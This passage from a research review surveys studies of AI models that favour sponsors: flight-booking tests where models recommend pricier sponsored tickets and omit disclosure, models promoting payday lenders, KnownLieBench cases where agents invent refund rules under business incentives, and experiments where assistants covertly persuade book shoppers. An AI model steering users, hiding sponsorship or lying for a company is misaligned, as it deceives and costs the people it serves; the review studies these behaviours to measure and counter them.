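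To test whether the tools matched ads to the request, the researchers sent 171 tools the same queries several times and then varied the topic or the intention, for example by asking to buy something rather than just naming it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between sets of ads was 0.94 when a query was repeated. It fell by 0.42 when the topic changed and by 0.40 when only the intention changed. Labeling didn't vary with the request in the same way, and a tool that failed to label its ads for a general question also failed to label them for someone ready to buy.

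Many of these ads are affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if the user buys. A tool may attach such a link to a product it would have listed anyway, so the link alone doesn't prove steering. To show steering, an outsider would have to see the same tool's results without the commission, which is again the baseline that Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence requires.

Operators, not advertising networks, inserted the ads on about half of the 226 servers, so rules for a few large networks would miss many of these ads. Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding standard fields to MCP results to show whether an item is paid for, who paid, why the tool selected it and where the link leads. The app could then show this information to the user even if the model left it out of its answer, but operators would still have to fill in the fields truthfully.

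### Disclosure rules and bills

In the United States, the FTC requires ads to carry a clear and conspicuous disclosure. In the European Union, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark every ad as advertising, name the party behind it and explain why this user got it. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that these rules assume a person sees the ad next to its label. When an AI agent reads the ad first, the label is just more text, and the agent may drop it. Experiments with shoppers can test whether people notice and understand the labels that do reach them.

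The rules also apply more clearly to a sponsored item than to a revenue term. The Digital Services Act defines an advertisement as information that a platform presents in return for payment specifically for promoting it. If the headphone shop trains its assistant to favour pairs with higher margins, the recommendation probably needs no ad label, because no sponsor has paid for it. Article 27 of the same law is more relevant to a revenue term, because it requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. However, a platform might be able to comply with a general sentence like the one on Spotify's help page, from which users could not learn the size of λ.

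Public promises may have more force in the United States, where the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company said ads didn't influence its answers while rewarding the model for ad revenue, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, but it would need evidence of how the company trained the model.

In 2026, as Ji and colleagues note, Senator Edward Markey asked seven major AI companies what safeguards they had for advertising in their assistants. He also introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would forbid ads to minors in chatbots. OpenAI already says it doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, so for ChatGPT the bill would mainly turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty. A ban on ads to minors would not stop a company from rewarding its model for keeping minors in conversation.

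## Tests of language models instructed to favour a sponsor

Researchers can get access to many of the models that companies build on, write their own commercial instruction, and count how often the model follows it in ways that harm the user. Outside auditors of a company's assistant have less control, because they can't see the company's instructions or switch them off to see what changes.

### A sponsored flight to Mumbai

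Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site and was instructed to favour three sponsoring airlines, picked at random. One version of the instructions read "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". A user then asked for a flight to Mumbai, and the model could choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and a similar unsponsored one at $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice the price, but at the midpoints of these ranges it costs more than twice as much.

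Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table covers five of the newest models. Its first column comes from this test, and the other two come from a second test, in which the user asked to book the unsponsored flight and the model brought up the sponsored one. The ranges cover richer and poorer users and, where the researchers tested both, answers with and without reasoning first.

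| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably than the user's choice | Didn't say it was sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

In the Claude and Gemini families, larger and newer models treated users much better than their predecessors did. They treated users slightly better in the GPT family and worse in the other four families.

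The first test forced a choice by asking the model to suggest a flight and, in the runs without reasoning, to add nothing else. A real assistant could show both flights with their prices and let the user decide, so these rates indicate whether a model tends to favour the sponsor or the traveller, but don't predict how often travellers would overpay. The test also had no run without the sponsorship instruction, but this matters less than it might because there is little other reason to recommend a similar flight that costs about $750 more.

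A model that recommends the sponsored flight is arguably doing its job, since shops also ask human staff to promote particular brands. Wu and colleagues worded the instruction as a suggestion so that a model could put the user first without disobeying. They also tried adding a sentence that told the model to act only in the customer's best interests. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still did so some of the time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, often more than 90% of the time. A company that relies on such a sentence to protect its users would therefore have to test it on the model it uses.

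### Richer users got the expensive ticket more often

Wu and colleagues also varied how wealthy the user seemed, for example by describing the customer as a neurosurgeon or as someone who worked long hours in a warehouse. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to richer users 64.1% of the time and to poorer users 48.6%. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper gives conflicting figures for Gemini 3 Pro, but all of them show a large gap.

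Reasoning before answering widened the gap. It raised the rate for richer users by 17.5 points and lowered it for poorer users by 9 points, although the decrease could be due to chance.

A system that weighs user value against revenue would behave in much the same way. An extra $750 matters less to a neurosurgeon than to a warehouse worker, so a smaller commission would outweigh the neurosurgeon's loss. But the neurosurgeon gets nothing for the extra $750. An assistant that guesses people's wealth and gives the rich worse advice is in effect charging them more without telling them.

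The two groups differed in their reasons for travelling as well as in wealth. The richer users wanted to see friends, go to a concert or join a professional retreat, while the poorer ones had to travel because a landlord had called or a relative's care had fallen through. Some models may have responded to the urgency of the trip. The runs in which Wu and colleagues gave the model the user's wealth as a number are better evidence of wealth's effect.

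### Sensitivity to the user's loss and the company's gain

In those runs, users had between $400 and $200,000, and the site earned a commission of 1%, 10% or 20% on sponsored tickets. Wu and colleagues fitted a formula to the models' choices. Let c be the price of the cheaper ticket, s the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The log-odds that the model recommends the sponsored ticket are

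a + β·(c − s)/w + γ·r·s

The middle term is the user's loss as a share of their wealth. An extra $750 is 15% of $5,000 but less than 0.4% of $200,000. The last term is the commission, which on a $1,350 ticket is $13.50 at 1% and $270 at 20%. A high β means the model's choice depends strongly on the user's loss, and a high γ means it depends strongly on the commission. Before fitting, Wu and colleagues rescaled both terms so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. They report the starting point, a, as a probability, α, which is how often the model recommends the sponsored ticket when both terms are average.

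For Qwen3 235B with reasoning, α is 0.67, β is 0.80 and γ is 0.23, so it recommends the sponsored ticket 67% of the time in an average case. The rate falls to 48% if the user's loss is one standard deviation larger, and rises to 72% if the commission is one standard deviation larger.

With reasoning, β was larger than γ for 20 of the 22 models in the fit. Wu and colleagues conclude that models adjust more readily to the user's interests than to the company's. This comparison depends on the ranges they chose, because wealth varied 500-fold and the commission only 20-fold. The formula also predicts individual choices poorly. On a scale where 0 means that wealth and commission don't help predict the choice and 1 means perfect prediction, the formula with reasoning scores below 0.14 for all but two models. The formula also can't measure the sensitivity of a model that always makes the same choice.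 Claude Opus 4.5 never recommended the sponsored ticket in these runs, so its β and γ both come out as zero.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. They also varied wealth and commission for one of the OpenAI models, GPT-3.5. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored ticket in 100 trials of each combination.

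| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Most of the effect of wealth appears between $500 and $5,000. Someone with $500 can't buy the sponsored ticket, so recommending it would earn the site nothing. Once users could afford the ticket, a 40-fold increase in wealth raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by only about 20 percentage points. Much of what looks like concern for the user could therefore be a judgement about whether a sale is possible.

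Wu and colleagues saw some signs of this too. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. When the user could afford neither, the average was 31.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the sponsored ticket in over 90% of cases.

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference to GPT-3.5's behaviour. The instruction seems to have worked as a rule to favour certain airlines, whatever they paid.

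Maier and colleagues also mistakenly report that their α for GPT-3.5, 0.81, closely matches the 0.86 that Wu and colleagues found. Their 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%, while 0.86 is already a probability, so the two base rates differ by about 17 percentage points. The result on commissions doesn't depend on this comparison.

### True statements and missing disclosures

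In the second test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored airline and asked the assistant to book a flight with it. Every model brought up the sponsored flight in at least some conversations. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every conversation, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so in more than 90%.

Wu and colleagues found no false statement about price, duration or stops in any reply. Omissions were a bigger problem. When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out its price 21% of the time on average, and older and weaker models accounted for most of these omissions. In 65% of mentions, the models did not say that the flight was sponsored.

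The models that steered users least did not disclose the sponsorship most often. Grok 4.1 Fast promoted the sponsored flight the most strongly of the five models in the table but was also the most likely to say that it was sponsored. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever praised the sponsored flight or mentioned the sponsorship. A company that picked a model for its low rate of steering could end up with one that rarely discloses sponsorship.

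The instructions didn't tell the models whether to reveal or hide the sponsorship, so the models may have left it out simply because nobody asked them to mention it. Adding a line asking for disclosure might fix much of the problem, but Wu and colleagues didn't test that.

The 65% figure also depends on which language model judges the replies. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies from their own run. GPT-4o found an undisclosed sponsorship in 33% of all replies, GPT-4o mini in 34%, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 5%. Neither paper reports human ratings that would show which model's judgments are correct.

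Non-disclosure is easy to mismeasure, as an early mistake by Maier and colleagues shows. Their judge could at first read the private reasoning a model wrote before its answer. That reasoning mentioned the sponsoring partners, so the judge wrongly counted the sponsorship as disclosed to the user, and the measured rate of non-disclosure was 3%.

The choice of judge affected the results of the first test too. The three judges put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71% for the same replies from the ten open-weight models. Differences between models scored by the same judge are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

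### Sponsors that could harm the user

In their third set of tests, Wu and colleagues used an instruction more favourable to users, asking the model to promote certain companies "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit".

In one version, the sponsors were study services and the user wanted help with a maths problem. Every model tried to solve the problem instead of withholding help to send the user to a sponsor. However, Grok 4.1 Fast added an advertisement in 47% of replies and Claude Opus 4.5 in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

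In the other version, the sponsors were two payday lenders, companies that make short-term loans at very high cost. The user needed money, for instance for rent or a younger brother's insulin. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders at most 1% of the time. The other nine models in this test did so at least 60% of the time, although the instruction allowed promotion only when it would help the user.

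Maier and colleagues found an even higher rate, 95.8% for their ten open-weight models and 200 out of 200 for the two from OpenAI. They counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would count as promoting them. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimate that fewer than 2% of replies were miscounted in this way. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because the true error rate could be up to about 10% even if all 30 replies were counted correctly. With a 10% error rate, the rate of promotion would still be well above 80%.

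### What a user can do with one sentence

Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could protect themselves. They added one of four requests, none longer than thirty tokens (words or parts of words), to the user's message in the first flight test.

| What the user added | Sponsored flight, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
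| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request almost eliminated the effect, according to all three judges. The table itself may have contributed little, despite the paper's title, because the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone reduced the rate to 2.4% in the open-weight models. In the original test, the user never said that price mattered. When the user does say so, the model no longer has to infer how to balance the user's interests against the sponsor's.

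That makes the method less useful when people don't know what to ask for. A commuter can ask for the cheapest headphones, but may not realise that weight matters until they start to hurt. A table also helps only if the assistant includes every relevant product and describes each one accurately. This test involved only two flights, and the model already had their details.

Maier and colleagues compare their request with the earlier attempt to protect users through the company's instructions. The company's instruction to serve only the customer lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table lowered it to zero. But the company's instruction didn't mention price, so this doesn't show that users have more influence than companies. A booking site could put the same request for a table in its own instructions.

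They make an exception for harmful products. They argue that someone in financial distress isn't in a position to shop around, so only safety training can help. That may be right, but they tested the four requests only on the flight task and never asked a model to compare a payday loan with other ways of paying the rent.

### Drug advertisements without an instruction

A model may favour a sponsor even when nobody asks it to. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested this in *Ad-verse Effects*, a paper with Mahmud Omar as first author, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. Shryock (2026) reports on the test in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*.

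The researchers tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 cases written by physicians. Each model saw a case either on its own or straight after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Everything else stayed the same, so the study has the baseline that the flight test lacks. According to a French summary, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), the models chose from four drugs in the main experiment, and the advertisement described its product without asking the model to recommend it.

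Across 258,559 responses, the share choosing the advertised drug rose from 35% without the advertisement to 47.6% with it, so about one in five responses that would have named another drug named the advertised one instead. In four combinations of model and case, the share rose from 0% to 100%.

As in the flight test, the effect differed greatly between models, which the average does not show. The French summary reports an increase of more than 20 points for the three Gemini models, 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, and no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models.

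The switches were often between medically acceptable treatments, and the advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This pattern fits the theory of small revenue weights, in which choices between nearly equal options change first. It also means that a doctor who checked only whether each answer was acceptable would miss most of the influence. The study didn't measure patients' costs or outcomes, so it can't show whether the switches did any harm.

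When models explained their choice in their own words, they mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of responses. But responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments on average, compared with 19.4% for other responses, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*.

ChatGPT's advertisements appear below a finished answer, so the study is closer to the case where an AI agent reads a paid listing in a tool's results before writing its answer.

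### Lying about what the company owes

A false statement by a model can be a lie or a mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test designed to tell the two apart. It covers eight kinds of customer service, from airline refunds to debt collection, and uses real laws and shop policies with invented companies. Each case has three steps.

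1. The model reads the policy and the customer's record, then answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to their card. Only cases that it answers correctly count.
2. The same model then talks to a simulated customer. Its private instructions give it a business reason to prefer another outcome, such as keeping the money in the company, but never tell it to lie.
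3. A judge model looks for false claims in the conversation. A claim counts as a lie only if the judge can quote the agent's exact words.

In one example, the agent denies a refund by inventing a rule about opened packages. The researchers also ran each case with no conflicting incentive, and with an explicit instruction to deny customers what the company owed them and give a false explanation. The table shows how often seven of the 18 models lied, averaged over three levels of customer trust.

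| Model | Incentive only | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.6% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.5% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

None of the 16 models with published figures lied more than 2.1% of the time when they had no conflicting incentive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose from 2.1% to 53% when it had a business reason to lie, so ignorance and ordinary error can't explain most of its false claims.

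How often a model lied when told to was a poor predictor of how often it lied when given only an incentive. MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the instruction to deceive about equally often, but only DeepSeek lied frequently without being told to. Newer models were not always more honest, as the two Gemini models show.

These figures may overstate how often models tell the most serious kind of lie. The first step checks only whether the model knows what the company owes, but the count of lies also includes other false claims, such as invented fees or deadlines. The researchers therefore made a stricter count for 15 models, using only conversations in which the agent never told the customer about the option they were entitled to. The average rate under an incentive fell from 21.9% to 14.7%, and the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. The researchers also checked the judge against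 two human annotators on 60 conversations. It agreed with them 93% of the time, although the humans rejected about 9% of the lies it had found.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements in their flight test, whereas many models lied often in KnownLieBench. The two tests used different models, but the tasks probably matter too. A booking assistant can promote a sponsor by recommending it and leaving things out. A refund agent's customer asks for something the company owes, and the truthful answer defeats the company's aim. If that explanation is right, a commercial recommender would seldom need to lie, because it can nearly always say something true and pleasant about the more expensive headphones. Checking its statements for errors would then reveal little about how it steers customers.

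### From an instruction to a reward

In all of these tests, the commercial influence is in the text given to a model that has already been trained. Wu and colleagues point out that a company could use a reward model instead, but they leave that for later work. The tests also don't cover whether the assistant asks biased questions, because it can't choose what to ask before making a recommendation.

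A model can weigh an instruction to favour a sponsor against what it has learned about treating users well. Claude Opus 4.5 often did this in the flight test and almost always did so with the payday lenders. Training with a revenue term makes profitable replies more likely without giving the model a request it can decline, and it could gradually weaken the habits that made the model resist the instruction. A model that does well on these tests might therefore still change if its developer started to reward sales.

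The size of the effect from instructions doesn't predict the size of the effect from training either. GPT-3.5's recommendations hardly changed when the commission rose from 1% to 20%, but a reward based on commission would be 20 times as large at the higher rate. Training might change recommendations less than a sentence in the instructions does if the revenue weight is small and the KL penalty is strong, or more if the weight is large.

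The tests are more useful for showing how models behave before they are trained on revenue. In the headphone example, a revenue term multiplied the odds of a profitable reply by about 2.2. If a company kept its sponsorship instruction and added a reward of that strength, a model that recommended the sponsor 28% of the time would do so 46% of the time. Models already often fail to disclose the sponsorship, and a revenue term would make this more common if disclosure reduces sales.

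Behaviour that never appeared in the tests is harder to predict. Zero cases in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a training run samples far more than 100 replies. If a profitable lie turns up even occasionally, training can reinforce it. The direct way to find out whether this happens is to train a model for the company's benefit and then repeat the test. KnownLieBench also did this on a small scale by fine-tuning open-weight models.

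## Experiments with human shoppers

The tests on flights and loans counted what a model recommended to an invented user. A real shopper can ignore the advice or notice the bias, so those counts don't measure how many people a biased assistant would sway. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured this with 2,012 readers who each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data.

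### Five ways to promote a book

The participants lived in the United States, read eBooks regularly and expected to receive the book they picked. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles from readers' lists of the decade's best books, at an average price of $7.40. The system randomly marked a fifth of the books in each set it showed as sponsored. Each person used one of five versions of the shop.

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top.
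- **Chat placement:** an assistant fetched the five books that best matched the request and put the sponsored one first. It showed each book's original description.
- **Persuasion:** the assistant wrote the descriptions itself. Its instructions told it to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products" and never to mention the sponsorship.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the assistant pushed just as hard, but the shop warned people beforehand and put a "Sponsored" tag on the promoted books.
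- **Concealed persuasion:** the assistant had to steer people subtly enough to avoid suspicion, for instance by keeping its descriptions similar in length.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported a bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
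| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

A shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Listing the sponsored books first added only 2 to 7 percentage points. Telling the assistant to promote them added another 34. If the promotion drove no one away from sponsored books, it persuaded nearly half of the shoppers who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one.

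Salvi and colleagues tested five models as the assistant, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant differences between them. That is surprising, because Claude Opus 4.5 mostly resisted the sponsor in Wu and colleagues' flight test. One explanation is that the sponsored flight cost the traveller hundreds of dollars more, while a sponsored book cost the reader nothing extra. Another is that the models' instructions described the shop as an experiment and, in two of the three persuasion versions, said that participants had consented to being deceived. A model that would resist an ordinary shop's request might comply under those conditions. The result is therefore better evidence of how well these models can persuade than of how readily they would do it for a business. It is also only rough evidence that they persuade equally well, because with about 80 people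 per model in each version, the experiment would miss a 15-point gap between two models at least half the time.

The persuasion versions also differ from current AI advertising. Qiu and Mei note that the major systems in use keep a visible boundary between ads and answers. The experiment tests what could happen if a company removed that boundary, or if a revenue term in training changed the wording in a similar way.

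### Steering by neglect

To find out how the assistants did it, Salvi and colleagues defined eleven tactics and had three language models look for them in every description, counting a tactic only when all three agreed. In the persuasion version, descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words longer than the others. They were 96 percentage points more likely to contain superlatives or emotional language and 65 points more likely to connect the book with the reader's own tastes. Outright false claims, such as an invented award, were only 3 points more common.

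The tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice made the other books less attractive. When an assistant attached caveats only to the unsponsored books, the reader was about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored one than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat, perfunctory descriptions of the unsponsored books and 12 points for personal appeals on behalf of the sponsored one. These are associations, because the assistants chose their own tactics, and readers who were easy to persuade may have prompted more of these tactics.

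The headphone shop's assistant could do the same by calling the plain pair "a basic option" and saying no more about it. A commuter would see the bias only by comparing how the assistant treats the two pairs, and has little reason to do that when reading one reply.

### What readers noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then looked at a list of every book the system had recommended to them and marked the ones it seemed to favour. Their score was the share of marked books that were sponsored, so someone who marked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Detection accuracy is the average score across the whole group.

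The low averages come mainly from people who noticed nothing. In the persuasion version, 22.3% reported a bias, and about 80% of the books they marked were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives roughly the 17.9% in the table. The score is lenient in one respect, since a person who saw three sponsored books and marked only one still scored 100%.

Some reports of bias were probably guesses. About 11% of people in the two placement versions also reported a bias, but the books they marked were sponsored only a little more often than chance would predict. The rate under concealed persuasion, 14.6%, was statistically indistinguishable from those rates. But the concealed version kept only about 40% of the extra sponsored choices that open persuasion had gained over chat placement, so a company worried about discovery would have to give up some of the income.

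The results for the labelled version are harder to interpret. Six in ten people there reported no bias, despite a warning at the start and a tag on every sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the tags but didn't connect them to the way the assistant described the books. But the survey asked about "bias", and someone who considered an openly labelled promotion fair could reasonably have answered no. If many did, 35.1% understates how many people knew which books the shop was promoting.

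### How much a label helps

The share of sponsored choices was 61.2% without the label and warning and 55.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is too imprecise to show whether labels work. The margin of error runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the label may have removed almost half of the effect of persuasion, or none of it. The two versions also belonged to separate experiments, one in January 2026 and one in February, so the researchers did not assign people at random between them. Still, more than half of the people who had the warning chose a sponsored book, which shows that a label can leave a great deal of influence in place.

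Labels on flattering chatbots seem to have a similar weakness. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels for an assistant that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Telling users that they were talking to an AI made no measurable difference to how they saw the assistant. When labels mentioned the flattery, people trusted the assistant slightly less and said they were slightly less likely to return, but the labels had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them.

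More specific disclosure may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes an AI's manipulative tactics to the user, and found that it significantly reduced how far people's beliefs shifted. A "Sponsored" tag identifies the promoted book but doesn't show shoppers that the assistant has undersold the other four. In the book shop, the equivalent would be a note that the assistant had added warnings only to books without a sponsor. Salvi and colleagues tested only the tag and the opening warning, so we don't know how many choices such a note would change.

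### Did the readers lose anything?

Participants chose twice between keeping the book and taking $1 in cash. They made the second choice after the researchers explained the purpose of the study and revealed which books were sponsored. Before that explanation, participants also rated the experience and their confidence that the book suited them, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version | Kept the book over $1 | Change after the explanation | Overall experience | Confidence in the book |
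|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | −1.2 points | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | −3.2 points | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Persuasion | 37.6% | −5.2 points | 4.16 | 3.79 |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.7% | −5.0 points | 4.03 | 3.78 |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | −5.2 points | 4.08 | 3.76 |

None of the differences in the first column is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistants had really convinced people, because those who had only given in to pressure should have readily taken the cash.

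The optimistic reading is that the steering did little harm. That is plausible for this shop because the system picked the sponsored book at random from the five that best matched the request, so the promoted book was no worse than the others on average. Suppose the five books are worth $0, $1, $2, $3 and $4 to a reader. A reader who can't tell them apart gets $2 of value on average, whether they choose blindly or take the sponsored book. Only readers who would have recognised a better book lose anything, and one who could always spot the best book would lose $2 on average.

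Shoppers would not have this protection if a shop promoted items for their profit margin. In the earlier headphones example, pair C earned the shop the most and suited the commuter the worst. An assistant that steered people towards C as effectively as these assistants steered them towards random books would do much more harm. Advertisers might instead pay to reach the people most likely to enjoy their product. Salvi and colleagues expect such matching to make persuasion even stronger, but it could also make the promoted item a better choice for the buyer.

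On a pessimistic reading, the choice between book and cash could not have revealed the harm, because participants made it before reading a page. It measured what they expected of the book, and in the persuasion versions the assistant had just written the description that shaped those expectations. The video-on-demand experiment had the same weakness. If the assistants oversold their books, more people should have kept them, and the rates under persuasion are 7 to 8 points higher than under chat placement. That gap may be due to chance or to the personal descriptions, which readers might value even from an honest assistant.

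The cash offer was also a coarse measure of how much participants valued the books. Nearly two thirds of them preferred $1 to a book that cost about $7, and in a pilot almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. The choice could only reveal a change in a book's value to a participant if that change crossed $1. For example, someone steered to a book worth $1.10 to them instead of $1.90 would keep the book either way, and someone steered to a worthless book instead of one worth 90 cents would take the cash either way.

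The second offer, after the explanation, seems closer to a measure of regret. Under persuasion, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book switched to cash, while five people switched the other way. However, the explanation covered the shop's motives, not the quality of the book, and Salvi and colleagues attribute the switches to resentment at being manipulated. Some people also switched in the chat placement version, where the assistant had not tried to persuade them. The share choosing the book fell by 3.2 points in that version and 5.2 points under persuasion, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

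Liang and colleagues' shoppers, by contrast, rated the service again after learning whether the product met their need. The readers in the book experiment never got equivalent information. After collecting the data, the researchers had logistical problems and paid people the price of the book instead of sending it. The pessimistic reading therefore seems right about the measure, but the optimistic one may still be right about these books.

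### Ads woven into the answer

The book shop's assistants were openly there to help people choose a product. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead built a chatbot that brought up products in conversations about other things. Their study, *GenAI Advertising*, appeared the following year as *Ads that Talk Back*. The system identified the topic of the conversation and built a profile of the user's interests, demographics and personality from the chat. It then picked one of ten products for that topic at random, and the chatbot worked that product into its answers until the topic changed.

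The 179 participants used the chatbot with no ads, with unlabelled ads, or with ads and a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49% did not notice any ads. People often noticed that the chatbot had mentioned a product but did not recognise this as advertising. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead. Users who ask rely on the company's own model to explain the company's advertising, so a model that had learned to protect revenue could mislead the users who had become suspicious.

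The instruction to advertise slightly lowered the model's benchmark scores, by roughly 2% on some tasks. But participants found replies with unlabelled ads more credible and more helpful than replies with no ads, perhaps because a named product makes an answer feel more concrete. The groups had only about 60 people each, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Participants who had the disclosure, however, found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, and many described the practice as manipulative or deceptive.

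Another experiment had a similar result. According to Ji and colleagues, *When AI advertises* (Qin, Lin and Zhang, 2026) found that an advertising disclosure lowered trust in the AI by making it seem less neutral, even when the user had asked about the advertised product. Ji and colleagues do not give the size of the effect.

### Side-by-side judgements of ads

All of these participants judged one assistant on its own. Seeing two replies side by side, as judges in RLHF usually do, might make a commercial element easier to spot. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected such comparisons in *LLMAdBench*. They took 258 conversations, kept the answer and the ad the same, and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared every pair of positions on six questions, once with a sponsorship label and once without, making 18,576 judgements.

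The preferred position depended on whether the ad was labeled. Without a label, people liked the ad best when it came late in the answer's text. They chose that position over a separate ad at the end in about 56% of the comparisons where they had a preference. With a label, they preferred the ad at the end about 59% of the time. They disliked ads at the front in both cases, and positions that made the ad easier to see tended to be less popular overall.

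If a company trained an assistant on the unlabelled comparisons, the reward model would learn to favour ads inside the answer over ads that stand apart from it. Training would encourage less visible advertising, even though no one had asked for it, because people found those replies smoother to read. The preference is only moderate, and because every reply contained an ad, the data can't show how much people would have preferred none. The benchmark also keeps the advice constant, so it doesn't test steering.

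Companies that use language models in place of human judges would get different results. Ai and colleagues gave the same comparisons to eight leading models. Each comparison had three possible answers, and the best model matched the human answer only about half the time. Even the most consistent model changed about a quarter of its decisions when the two replies swapped places. Nearly all the models preferred the ad at the end, whether or not it had a label. Following the models' preferences here would keep ads more separate from answers than following people's preferences would, but only by accident. With agreement this low, the models are a poor check on any commercial reward.

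### Would satisfaction ratings register steering?

In the book experiment, moving from search to chat raised the average rating of the experience by 0.31 points. Adding persuasion to the chat changed the average by 0.004 points. The ratings show that people liked chatting, but an assistant trained on them would have received almost no signal about whether people object to steering.

In that comparison, the chat placement assistant used the books' original descriptions, while the persuading assistants wrote personal ones. Salvi and colleagues didn't test an honest assistant that wrote personal descriptions of all five books. Such an assistant might have scored higher than either, which would mean that steering lowered the ratings and the better descriptions made up for it. The margin of error also allows for a true loss of up to 0.125 points, which a company with millions of ratings could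 detect.

But a loss that small would do little to offset a revenue term. The company would get 34 more sponsored choices per hundred conversations, while the score would fall by at most an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. In the RLHF formula, U would be nearly the same for an honest reply and a steering one, so even a small λ would be enough to make training favour the steering reply.

Ratings seem to change more when people find out about the influence. The labelled version of the book shop scored 0.13 points below the unlabelled one, although this could be chance. Tang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues found that disclosure reduced trust, and in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, average trust in the AI's good intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51 when the interface exposed its tactics. Those users were right to trust it less, but a company that trains on ratings would see them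 fall when it disclosed the steering and not when it only steered. If the assistant decides whether to mention a sponsor, training would reward it for staying silent, which many models already do without such training.

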